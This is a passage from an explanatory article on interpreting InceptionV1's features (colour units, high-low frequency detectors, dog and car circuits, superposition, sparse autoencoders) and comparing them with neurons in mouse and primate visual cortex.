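When Gorton plotted the features by similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the hand-made families. An ordinary dictionary, learned without the rotated versions, separated the families less clearly. The formula guarantees that rotated copies will end up together, so their grouping proves little, but the gaps between curves, fur and colour are not guaranteed and are reasonable evidence that the larger families are more than labels. Some boundaries are still blurred. For example, one cluster contains corners and "divots", the researchers' term for sharp curves, in a continuous range from angular to rounded.

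### Where the departures come from

Most of this would not surprise physiologists. A teaching page from Hanover College describes colour-sensitive "blobs" in V1, with orientation-selective cells between them. In 1987 Hubel and Margaret Livingstone reported a similar division in V2, between stripes of colour-selective cells and stripes sensitive to orientation or brightness. *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway* (Lennie and Movshon, 2005) reviews both kinds of information together, along the route from the retina to the cortex. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2020) starts from recordings that show sensitivity to texture in V2 but not V1.

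Colour and texture units therefore contradict only the short version of the hierarchy, which leaves out the cells that respond to colour and texture. The network's units may still differ from those cells in detail.

Colour and form also separate in networks. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and coarse colour detectors in the other. Voss and colleagues report that this happens every time AlexNet is retrained, and also in other architectures with split early layers. Training on Places, a collection of scene photographs, produces the same separation, so ImageNet's categories are not responsible.

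The split does not seem to create the division either. Voss and colleagues studied an InceptionV1 that has no split between its first two convolutional layers. They took the absolute values of the weights between those layers and looked for the strongest pattern in which units connect to which. This pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, both in a version trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places.

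Branches do affect where units end up. All nine black-and-white versus colour units in mixed3a are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. The chance of this happening at random is less than one in 100 million. All 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are also in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 units. The large filters may suit curves, but filter size alone cannot explain why the same kind of branch specialises in colour in one layer and curves in the next.

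Other features depend more on the architecture. Cadena and colleagues found far less tolerance of phase in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 than in those of VGG-19, although both networks had learned the same task. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that skip connections are the cause.

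A bottleneck near the start of a network can restore the biological order. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers limited the number of units in a network's second layer to imitate the retina's limited output. Trained on greyscale images, the network developed centre-surround units first and oriented edge units later. With colour images, a bottleneck also changes which hues the units prefer. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports that narrow networks learned a simple colour code at the bottleneck, with units tuned to the extremes of red, green and blue. It suggests that this code allows later units to become selective for very specific hues. InceptionV1 has no such bottleneck in its first layers, which may be why it detects oriented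 edges first and builds its round colour units later.

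## High-low frequency detectors: a surprise in networks, then a parallel in mice

Fifteen of the 256 units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and to smooth content on the other. The circuits researchers named them high-low frequency detectors. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance, so feathers or gravel have a high spatial frequency and an out-of-focus lawn has a low one. The five expectations give no reason to look for such units, and the researchers were surprised to find them. In 2026 neuroscientists reported cells in mouse V1 with a similar preference, which raises the question of whether research on a network had predicted their existence.

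### What the fifteen units respond to

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues began with feature visualization. Every synthesised image had a busy side and a smooth side. For unit 136 they added the diversity term, which makes the images for one unit differ from each other, and the contrast between the two sides remained in all of them.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated unit 136 showed a sharp object, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. Others did not depend on blur. One showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and another showed the text of a watermark. The units respond to a change in frequency whether or not an object ends there, so they do not detect object boundaries on their own.

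To measure the tuning curves, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated them. They also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that a unit's preferred orientation did not depend on one particular pair of patterns. Each unit responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. The range is 360 degrees rather than 180 because a half turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, which produces a different stimulus.

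The evidence that the units respond to nothing else comes mainly from the diversity images, and it is reasonable but not conclusive.

### Two components in different arrangements

A network could build a high-low frequency detector in at least two ways. It could combine units that already compare textures across a border of one orientation. Or it could combine units with no preferred direction, some that detect fine texture and some that detect coarse texture, so that the detector's direction comes entirely from their spatial arrangement.

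In InceptionV1, a detector's direction depends mostly on the spatial arrangement of its input weights. The conv2d2 units with strong connections to detector 110 fall into two groups, one responding to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones. One of these groups excites the detector from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found the same two groups feeding the other detectors, with the weights arranged at different angles.

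To check that the groups were real, they factorised the weights, which means approximating a large table of numbers by products of much smaller ones. If *W*ⱼ(*x*, *y*, *i*) is the weight from unit *i* at position (*x*, *y*) to detector *j*, the approximation is

*W*ⱼ(*x*, *y*, *i*) ≈ *P*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) *h*ᵢ + *Q*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) *l*ᵢ.

The number *h*ᵢ is earlier unit *i*'s share in a high-frequency component, and *l*ᵢ is its share in a low-frequency one. All the detectors use the same two lists of shares, none of which can be negative. Each detector has its own grids *P*ⱼ and *Q*ⱼ, whose entries can be positive or negative and determine where each component excites or inhibits the detector. A 3×3 filter over the 192 units of conv2d2 has 1,728 weights, but once the shared lists are known, this description needs only 18 numbers per detector, nine for each grid.

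For example, the earlier unit with the largest share in the high-frequency component has *h* = 0.93. If its share in the other component is zero, and *P* is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, then its weights are +0.93 on the left and −0.93 on the right. In the real grids, the two components have nearly opposite patterns, so wherever fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it.

The factorisation produces two components whether or not they are meaningful. To test them, Schubert and colleagues showed the network patterns of a single frequency at many rotations. One component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and rotation had little effect on either. The high-frequency component also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appeared on the high-frequency side of the synthesised images.

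Part of this result could come from the architecture, because a 1×1 filter in InceptionV1 compresses the output of conv2d2 into a few channels before the 3×3 filter combines them. But the researchers recovered similar components in networks without that bottleneck. They also report that unit 181 in conv2d2 is an exception to the pattern. Its weights to detector 70 resemble those of an ordinary fine-texture unit, although it already compares textures across a border and might be expected to contribute along the line where the two sides meet.

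This construction resembles the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962. High-low frequency detectors get their orientation from the arrangement of inputs that largely lack one, just as simple cells in the proposal get theirs from the arrangement of geniculate cells. The third expectation, complexity by combination, therefore holds for a feature that nobody had used it to predict.

### From a frequency change to an object boundary

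A small invented unit shows what the arrangement achieves. Let *H* be 1 on a side with fine texture and 0 otherwise, and let *L* be 1 on a side with smooth, coarse content and 0 otherwise. The unit's score before the ReLU is

*H*(left) − *H*(right) + *L*(right) − *L*(left).

With texture on the left and blur on the right, the score is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Uniform texture gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. The mirror image of the first pattern gives 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A mirrored unit, with every sign reversed, responds only to the mirrored pattern. The last column shows a later unit that adds the two outputs.

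| Image | Score | Unit after ReLU | Mirrored unit after ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture left, blur right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform texture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform blur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur left, texture right | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The later unit responds to the border whichever side has the texture. This repeats the step from simple to complex cells, with texture and blur in place of light and dark. The complex Gabor units of conv2d1 use the same kind of union over cases.

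The real network does something very similar. Unit 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. It is strongly excited by detectors that respond to a frequency change across a vertical line, whichever side has the higher frequency, and the positive weights lie along that line. Schubert and colleagues grouped the detectors' connections to four boundary units by orientation, ignoring which side had the higher frequency, and the weights within each group were very similar.

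These units combine frequency with other cues. Unit 345 also takes input from edge units, colour-contrast units and units that detect the ends of lines. An edge unit would respond to a brightness difference between two smooth surfaces, which a frequency detector would largely miss. The frequency detector can help where a textured object and its background have the same average brightness. Neither cue is reliable alone, since an edge may be a stripe on a shirt and a change in frequency may be a watermark.

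The weights can also be negative. High-low frequency detectors inhibit unit 314, a double-boundary detector, at places and angles where the object should continue. A frequency change there is evidence that the object has ended too soon.

Boundary detection is the family's largest role but not its only one. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the fifteen detectors. Eight of the top 20 detected boundaries of some kind. Others detected bumps, sharp curves, line-like shapes, textures, or a centre that differs from its surround. The ranking measures connection strength, not how often the connections matter on photographs, so it gives only a rough idea of how the network uses the detectors.

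### Other networks, and a candidate prediction

Schubert and colleagues found individual units of the same kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The units appeared about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% of the way through the two Inception networks, measured as a layer's position divided by the number of layers. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet has only eight layers and moving to the next one changes the figure by more than ten percentage points. Still, these very different designs all have the units in their early layers and build them from the same two components.

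There is less evidence from networks trained on other data. In an AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, the researchers found three candidate detectors, for frequency changes from top to bottom, bottom to top and left to right. They expect to find such detectors in networks trained on most practical datasets, but accept that someone could construct artificial images from which a network would not learn them.

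*Zoom In*, published in 2020 before the full study of these units, made three deliberately speculative claims. One was "universality", the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. Olah and colleagues wondered whether it extended to brains. Curve detectors could not provide a fresh test, because physiologists already knew of curve-sensitive cells in monkeys. A better test would be to find a feature in a network first and then look for it in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

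They also explained why a resemblance might not be enough to show that two systems share a feature. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies could respond to many of the same photographs but differ in important ways. Researchers need to characterise the feature in both systems and then find that similar connections produce it. Mouse research has since met part of that standard.

### Finding what excites a mouse neuron

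Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, asked how much an image can change and still excite a particular cell. Earlier experiments had mostly used gratings or familiar objects, which limit the answer to changes the experimenter has thought of. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, moved edges around, so they could find that a complex cell tolerated shifts of an edge.

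Ding and colleagues used a procedure called an inception loop. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each, and recorded thousands of V1 neurons by calcium imaging, in which active cells become brighter under a microscope. Overnight, they trained a model to predict each neuron's response to any image and used it to synthesise new images. The next day, they showed the mouse these images and recorded the same neurons.

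The model is a convolutional network with three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate output for each neuron. It also corrects for eye movements, pupil size and running. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the best that noisy recordings allow.

For each neuron, the researchers first found the single image that excited the model neuron most. Then they synthesised 20 images that differed as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of that response. They adapted this method from the one that Cadena and colleagues had used on VGG-19. It minimises

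*L* = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*₀, 0) − *λ* min *d*(*I*ᵢ, *I*ⱼ),

where *r*₀ is the response to the single best image, *r*ᵢ is the response to image *I*ᵢ, and *d* measures how much two images differ. The first term is a penalty for images that fall below 85%, and it disappears once they all reach that level. The second term rewards the difference between the two most similar images, with *λ* setting its strength. Rewarding the average difference instead could let the images fall into a few clusters of near-duplicates.

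A convolutional model might produce network-like images regardless of the data it was trained on, so Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated cells. They generated noisy responses from ideal simple and complex cells, trained models on those responses in the same way, and synthesised images. The images for simple cells were nearly identical striped patches, while those for complex cells had stripes of the same orientation and width but different phases. The method therefore recovers the classical cell types when they are present.

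### Two-part receptive fields

Some real neurons behaved like the simulated simple cells, and a small subset behaved like the complex ones. Others responded to any piece of a particular texture, much like the texture units in VGG-19. Many had a receptive field with two parts, a variable part that responded to different pieces of one texture and a fixed part that preferred one pattern in one position. The University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026) gives a bird's plumage as an example of what the variable part might respond to, and the arrangement of mouth and nose in a face as an example for the fixed part.

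To test this description, Ding and colleagues built images directly from it:

image = *m*_V *T* + *m*_F *M*.

Here *T* is a random crop of a large synthesised texture, and *M* is the single best image. The masks *m*_V and *m*_F select the variable and fixed parts of the field. If *m*_V covers the whole field, the image is all texture, which a neuron should prefer if it tolerates shifts everywhere. The researchers then compared the responses in living mice.

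| Images shown to the mice | Response | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% | The single best image |
| Two-part images | 86% | The varied images |
| Full-texture images | 31% | The varied images |
| Random changes to the best image | 55% | The varied images |
| Photographs similar to the best image | 63% | The varied images |

The recorded 75% for the varied images was close to the model's prediction of 85%, though somewhat lower. The images with random changes and the similar photographs were both nearer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were, yet they excited the neurons less. This means the neurons tolerate particular kinds of change, not just small ones. The difference between 86% and 31% is the best evidence for two parts, because the two sets of images differ mainly in whether texture fills the whole field.

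Both parts contribute, but the variable part contributes more. The response to the best image fell to 74% when the researchers blanked out the fixed part, and to 33% when they blanked out the variable part. The response to the two-part images fell to 55% when they filled the fixed part with random pieces of photographs. The 74% and 55% figures have different baselines, but they suggest that the wrong pattern in the fixed part may suppress a neuron rather than just fail to excite it.

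The experiments also addressed several simpler explanations. A classifier could tell from the activity of the V1 population which of two varied images the mouse had seen, with a median accuracy of 80%. This is evidence against the possibility that the varied images all looked the same to the mouse because its vision is coarse. Electrode recordings gave similar results to calcium imaging. Neither eye movements nor the ordinary arrangement of a centre and an opposing surround explained the division. In the press release, Alexander Ecker, one of the Göttingen researchers, says that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model", and the recordings support this for the two-part structure.

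In nine of the 14 mice, the researchers tested neurons chosen for their high tolerance of change. In the other five, they chose at random among neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the model predicted well. They reported that the findings held in those mice too.

### Frequency and boundaries in the mouse

The link with high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons in six mice. In about 77% of them, the preferred texture in the variable part had a higher median frequency than the pattern in the fixed part. About 5% showed the opposite.

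Ding and colleagues suspected that such cells help separate objects from their backgrounds. They took more than a million patches from photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked, and used the model to find the patches that excited each neuron most. In these patches, the edge of the bird tended to follow the division between the neuron's two parts more closely than in random patches.

They then replaced the bird and its background with striped patterns, keeping the outline. The stripes could differ across the outline in frequency (stripe width), orientation or both, or a single pattern could fill the whole image. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single pattern, but 99.1% of the modelled mouse neurons preferred an image with a boundary. Of all the modelled mouse neurons, 39.2% preferred a boundary made by frequency alone, 21.6% by orientation alone, and 38.3% by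 both. In total, 77.5% preferred an image with a frequency difference and 59.9% preferred one with an orientation difference.

The 99.1% should be compared with about 75%, the figure expected if neurons had no preference, because three of the four equally large sets of images contained boundaries. The result is still far above that, and the simulated cells showed the opposite preference. In ordinary photographs, frequency affected neurons' predicted responses in the expected direction but explained little of their variation. When the researchers varied the content of the fixed part, the median correlation between its frequency and the predicted response was −0.14. For the variable part, it was 0.09.

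All these boundary tests were run in the model. In recordings, the two-part images excited the mice's neurons, which indirectly supports the frequency preference those images show. But the mice did not see the striped birds, and recordings have not confirmed that their neurons prefer a boundary formed by a difference in frequency to one formed by a difference in orientation.

### How close is the parallel?

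Ding and colleagues write that the mouse cells they studied closely resemble the network's high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that both systems may use such responses to find boundaries. The comparison is qualitative, based on a shared preference for different frequencies in different parts of the receptive field and on a plausible shared use.

The comparison also leaves out a difference. In InceptionV1, fine and coarse texture components supply the two sides of a detector, and both mostly ignore the pattern's rotation. The closest mouse equivalent would be a neuron that responds to a range of textures in both parts of its field. Ding and colleagues tested a description of that kind, with a separate shift-tolerant texture in each part, and it matched the neurons' preferred images less well and excited the neurons less. On the low-frequency side, mouse neurons seem to respond to a particular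 pattern in a particular place, while the network's detectors seem to respond to smoothness in general. This difference could partly reflect the two groups' different methods. Synthesising varied images for the fifteen units in mixed3a would show whether those units also have a fixed side.

Researchers also have not shown that the network and mouse circuits match, which Olah and colleagues considered necessary. The network's weights show how fine and coarse components combine into a detector, and how later units use it. There is no comparable evidence yet about the inputs to a two-part mouse cell or how other cells use its output.

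Mice are also an awkward test of a hierarchy that Hubel and Wiesel described in cats and monkeys. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that the preferred images of mouse V1 neurons have complex structures, unlike the Gabor-like fields of primates. Two-part fields could therefore be peculiar to mice, or to animals that do more of their visual processing in V1. Ding and colleagues say it will be important to compare other species, including nonhuman primates. They do mention one hint from people, who often see a region of higher spatial frequency as the object and one of lower frequency as the background.

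Whether the mouse result counts as a successful prediction is a separate question. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Chris Olah took the strong view that it does, saying that researchers found high-low frequency detectors first in artificial networks and then in "rats or mice". He also called the broader idea that many systems converge on the same features "wild speculation" from a few data points.

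The mouse finding came after the network one, but the mouse group does not seem to have set out to test a prediction. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) described early results as a tolerance confined to one part of the receptive field. A 2023 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, linked this division of the receptive field to boundaries defined by spatial frequency. The method for synthesising images has no term that favours a frequency contrast, so the two-part structure probably did not come from looking for the network's feature. That makes the resemblance more convincing than if the researchers had tested only high-low patterns.

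The interpretation was less independent. *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, who later co-wrote the 2026 study, for discussing possible connections with neuroscience. Interest in such boundaries also predates the network research, since Ding and colleagues cite physiological work from 2006 on how the cortex responds to boundaries defined by different cues. The network research drew attention to one specific kind of texture boundary and named it before the mouse results appeared. This is a modest success for the idea of universality, weaker than the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had hoped a prediction would provide.

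If the parallel holds, similar images and a similar problem could explain it, as they do for edge filters, without any deeper similarity between the systems. Objects often have finer or coarser texture than their surroundings, and a system can use that difference to separate them. For the network, Schubert and colleagues emphasise the blur that cameras produce behind an object in focus. A mouse doesn't learn to see from photographs, so its cells would have to use frequency differences in ordinary scenes, whether these come from the surfaces themselves or from the optics of its eye.

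### Which neurons connect to which

The mouse study is also relevant to the second expectation, that tolerance comes from combining the outputs of less tolerant cells. Hubel and Wiesel could not test this directly. The MICrONS project has since recorded more than 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, and then traced connections between the same cells with an electron microscope.

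Ding and colleagues used a model of these recordings to measure each neuron's tolerance. Their diversity index compares the average difference *d* between a neuron's varied images with the values for ideal simple and complex cells:

*D* = (*d* − *d*_simple) / (*d*_complex − *d*_simple).

An ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The analysis covered 706 connected pairs of excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of V1, formed by 19 neurons that send signals and 570 that receive them. For comparison, the researchers used 18,162 pairs in which the sender's axon passed within 5 micrometres of the other cell's dendrites without forming a synapse.

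On average, the index was 0.16 higher in the receiving neuron than in the sending one. In the control pairs, the second neuron's index was 0.14 higher, so the 19 senders were less tolerant than the neurons around them, whether or not they were connected. Only the extra 0.02 relates to the connections, and it was barely significant (*P* = 0.04). The average index of the receiving neurons also did not differ from that of the control neurons.

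Less tolerant sending neurons also formed more synapses for each millimetre that their axons ran alongside other cells' dendrites. The rank correlation was −0.49, but it rests on only 19 neurons. Ding and colleagues conclude that the connections form a hierarchy of increasing tolerance, even within a single part of V1. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a network in which most connections have little to do with tolerance.

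The index was estimated indirectly, which adds some uncertainty. MICrONS recorded responses to videos, so the researchers first trained a model on those responses, had it predict responses to photographs, and trained a second model on the predictions. In three other mice, the index from this two-stage method had a correlation of 0.46 with the index from direct recordings of responses to photographs. Random errors of this kind would tend to hide a real difference between connected and unconnected pairs, so the true effect could be larger than 0.02.

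Even a rise in tolerance from one cell to the next would not establish the mechanism. Testing the 1962 scheme, or finding out how a neuron gets one fixed and one variable part, requires knowing most of the inputs to a single cell. The 706 pairs are spread over 570 receiving neurons, an average of about 1.2 known inputs each. Ding and colleagues expect more complete reconstructions of the MICrONS data to show how several inputs jointly produce a two-part receptive field.

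## From parts to objects, and why one neuron is often not one feature

A curve unit in mixed3b combines lines and small curves in particular positions, which fits the third expectation. It is harder to test whether later units detect dogs and cars in the same way, because they have wider receptive fields and more inputs, and no simple set of drawings covers what they might respond to. The best-known evidence comes from two InceptionV1 circuits that Olah and colleagues described in *Zoom In*. Both support the third expectation, but the car circuit also contradicts the fourth, that each unit represents one feature.

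### Dog heads that face left and right

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit of such units through four layers. For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other at each step. Later units are excited by both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

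Position matters throughout. For example, a head excites the units for a head with a neck only when it is on the correct side. Where the pathways join, the regions of positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts converge on the same point.

A simplified version shows what the inhibition contributes. Let *l* be how well a patch of the image matches a left-facing head, and *r* how well it matches a right-facing one. After inhibition and the ReLU, the two pathways give max(0, *l* − *r*) and max(0, *r* − *l*). A later unit that adds them gives

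max(0, *l* − *r*) + max(0, *r* − *l*) = |*l* − *r*|.

A clear left-facing head might have *l* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, so the later unit outputs 0.7. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout might match both patterns equally, with *l* = *r* = 0.65, so the unit outputs 0. Without the inhibition, it would add *l* and *r* and output 1.3 for both images. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found the more elaborate solution, since a network could recognise most dogs from a jumble of parts.

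This is a union over cases, like the one that makes complex Gabor units tolerate a swap of light and dark, but this one tolerates changes in the direction a head faces. It extends the second expectation well beyond the small shifts Hubel and Wiesel had in mind.

Olah and colleagues note that eyes, snouts and fur also influence the later units more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways, so a jumble of parts may still excite these units to some degree. The direct connections are probably useful, because in the simplified circuit a dog facing the camera would match both patterns equally and produce no response. The evidence for this circuit is thinner than for curves. *Zoom In* interprets the weights but leaves for later work the test of editing them to see whether the responses change as predicted.

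### Where the car goes after mixed4c

A unit in mixed4c responds to cars. It has positive weights from window units at the top of its filter and from wheel units at the bottom, so it is almost a textbook example of a complex feature built by combining simpler ones.

The car unit in mixed4c excites several units in the next layer, mixed4d, that mostly respond to dogs. Mixed4d has no car unit of its own. Olah and colleagues use the term superposition for this spreading of a feature over many units, which presumably allows the network to fit more features into a limited number of units.

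The standard example of a polysemantic unit is unit 55 in mixed4e (4e:55), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, with no subtle property common to all three. A dog-head unit that responds to both left-facing and right-facing heads is different, because both are views of the same thing. The distinction depends partly on what people regard as related, but cat legs and car fronts are unrelated enough to make this case clear.

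The car circuit also helps explain why polysemantic units exist. InceptionV1 had a unit for cars alone and then mixed its output with other features, such as dogs, so training mixed features that the network could already tell apart. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". It is plausible that the mixing helps the network, but the circuit alone does not establish this.

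### Three features in two units

An invented example shows how units can mix features without losing information. Suppose unit *A* responds to dogs that face left and unit *B* to dogs that face right. The network also has to represent cars but has no third unit, so a car excites both. Written as a pair of responses, a left-facing dog is (1, 0), a right-facing dog is (0, 1) and a car is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between the car's direction and either dog's is 0.71, where 0 would mean no overlap.

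Three units in the next layer can still separate the features. Their outputs are max(0, *A* − *B*) for a left-facing dog, max(0, *B* − *A*) for a right-facing dog and max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) for a car.

| In the image | *A* | *B* | Later left-dog unit | Later right-dog unit | Later car unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-facing dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
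| Both dogs at the same place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct. The last is wrong because two overlapping dogs produce the same responses as a car. The scheme works only if the features that share units rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues make the same point about the real network, which can recover the dog feature in a later layer as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

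Real layers have hundreds of units, so the overlaps can be much smaller. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a later unit that detects one of them picks up only a tenth of the other's strength, and adding a small negative constant before the ReLU can remove that.

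In 2022, researchers at Anthropic produced superposition in toy networks whose features they had chosen in advance. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), when the important features outnumbered the units, a network reduced its error by compressing several features into overlapping directions. The researchers had designed the toy networks to encourage this, so the result shows that training can produce superposition but does not show how common it is in a network like InceptionV1.

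### What happens to the reading of weights

The later car unit in the invented example has positive weights from *A* and *B*. Researchers who knew *A* and *B* only as dog units would conclude that the network builds a car out of two dogs facing opposite ways. They might decide that the third expectation had failed, although the layer had only passed on a car feature that an earlier layer had already assembled.

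Listing every meaning of each unit does not solve the problem. Olah and colleagues note that when a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, there are effectively 25 connections, which researchers cannot consider individually because they all share the same weights. If 4e:55 has a positive weight to a later unit that responds to cars and dogs, the reason may be that the front of a car is good evidence of a car. But the same weight also lets a cat's face excite the later unit, and weights from other units may or may not cancel that effect. With three meanings on one side and two on the other, there are six possible connections, and researchers cannot tell from the weight alone which of them matter. A chain of three units with five meanings each has 125 possible paths.

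This is why the circuits researchers made much faster progress in the early layers, and why Olah and colleagues called polysemantic units a major challenge for their approach. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into pure features or to train networks that don't develop polysemantic units.

### Deleting selective units

Deletion tests how much a network depends on a unit, whatever the unit's meanings are. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixed the output of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance suffered. They compared this damage with the unit's selectivity for a class of image:

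selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most and *μ*₂ is its average response to all the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Three networks trained on images did not seem to rely on units that each stand for one kind of object, because deleting the most selective units did not consistently do the most damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so deleting less selective units tended to do more damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, deleting highly selective units did no more damage than deleting other units.

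The negative correlation is weaker evidence against the hierarchy than it seems, because most of it came from the early layers. Useful edge and curve units there should have low class selectivity, since many classes share edges and curves. The later layers are a fairer test, because object units should be there if the hierarchy holds. In those layers, selectivity was unrelated to importance.

Morcos and colleagues warn that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as orientation. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which deleting units sharply tuned to orientation reduced accuracy more than deleting poorly tuned ones. This agrees with the evidence that the early layers depend on the oriented units the hierarchy predicts.

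A unit can also be important for one class but have little effect on overall performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some single units matter a great deal for accuracy on specific classes. It then applied a random rotation to a layer, replacing its units with the same number of random mixtures of them. The original units were more specialised towards particular classes than the mixtures, although the difference for overall accuracy was small. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing selective units worsened performance on their preferred category and improved it on the others.

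If a network spread its features over units at random, the rotation would have made no difference. Single units are therefore a better guide to what a network represents than arbitrary directions, but some other directions may be better than single units.

Individual units may also be a worse guide to features in later networks than in InceptionV1. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization, which InceptionV1 lacks, made units in CIFAR-10 networks considerably less selective for class, even though the units carried more information about class. One would expect this combination if each unit helped recognise several classes.

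### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If features are directions rather than units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on a layer's recorded responses. It applies the idea behind Olshausen and Field's sparse coding to the activity of a layer instead of to patches of an image. If *x* is the list of all the units' responses at one position, the autoencoder approximates it by

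*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,

where each *d*ᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, *f*ᵢ is the strength of that feature and *b* is a constant. Training again minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, whose strength is *λ*. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units. For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton used eight times as many.

The invented example shows why the penalty helps to find mixed features. A dictionary with only the two dog directions can reconstruct a car, (1, 1), by activating both features at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. If the dictionary also contains a direction of length 1 along the diagonal, that feature alone can reconstruct the car at strength 1.41. The penalty favours the dictionary with the car direction because its total activity is lower.

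Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that the circuits researchers had surveyed by hand. Some features in mixed3b closely matched the known curve units, and others were additional curve detectors that filled several of the gaps between those units.

The method also decomposed units that had been hard to classify. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which did not fit any of the survey's families, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

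The most striking case is unit 359 in mixed3b, a "double curve" unit that split mainly into three features. Two responded to one curve each, but the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher *λ*. As *λ* rose, the third feature's maximum response fell, and those of the two single-curve features rose.

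The trend supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents its results as examples, not as a systematic survey. The curve features are among the more convincing ones because they can be tested with drawn curves, independently of the autoencoder.

To save computing time, Gorton used only one of each layer's parallel branches in the main experiments on mixed3a and mixed3b, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best. Gorton later corrected this assumption in an appendix, after training an autoencoder on all of mixed3b. No feature lay entirely within the 5×5 branch, and many were spread over several branches. The features already found remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on a single branch will miss others.

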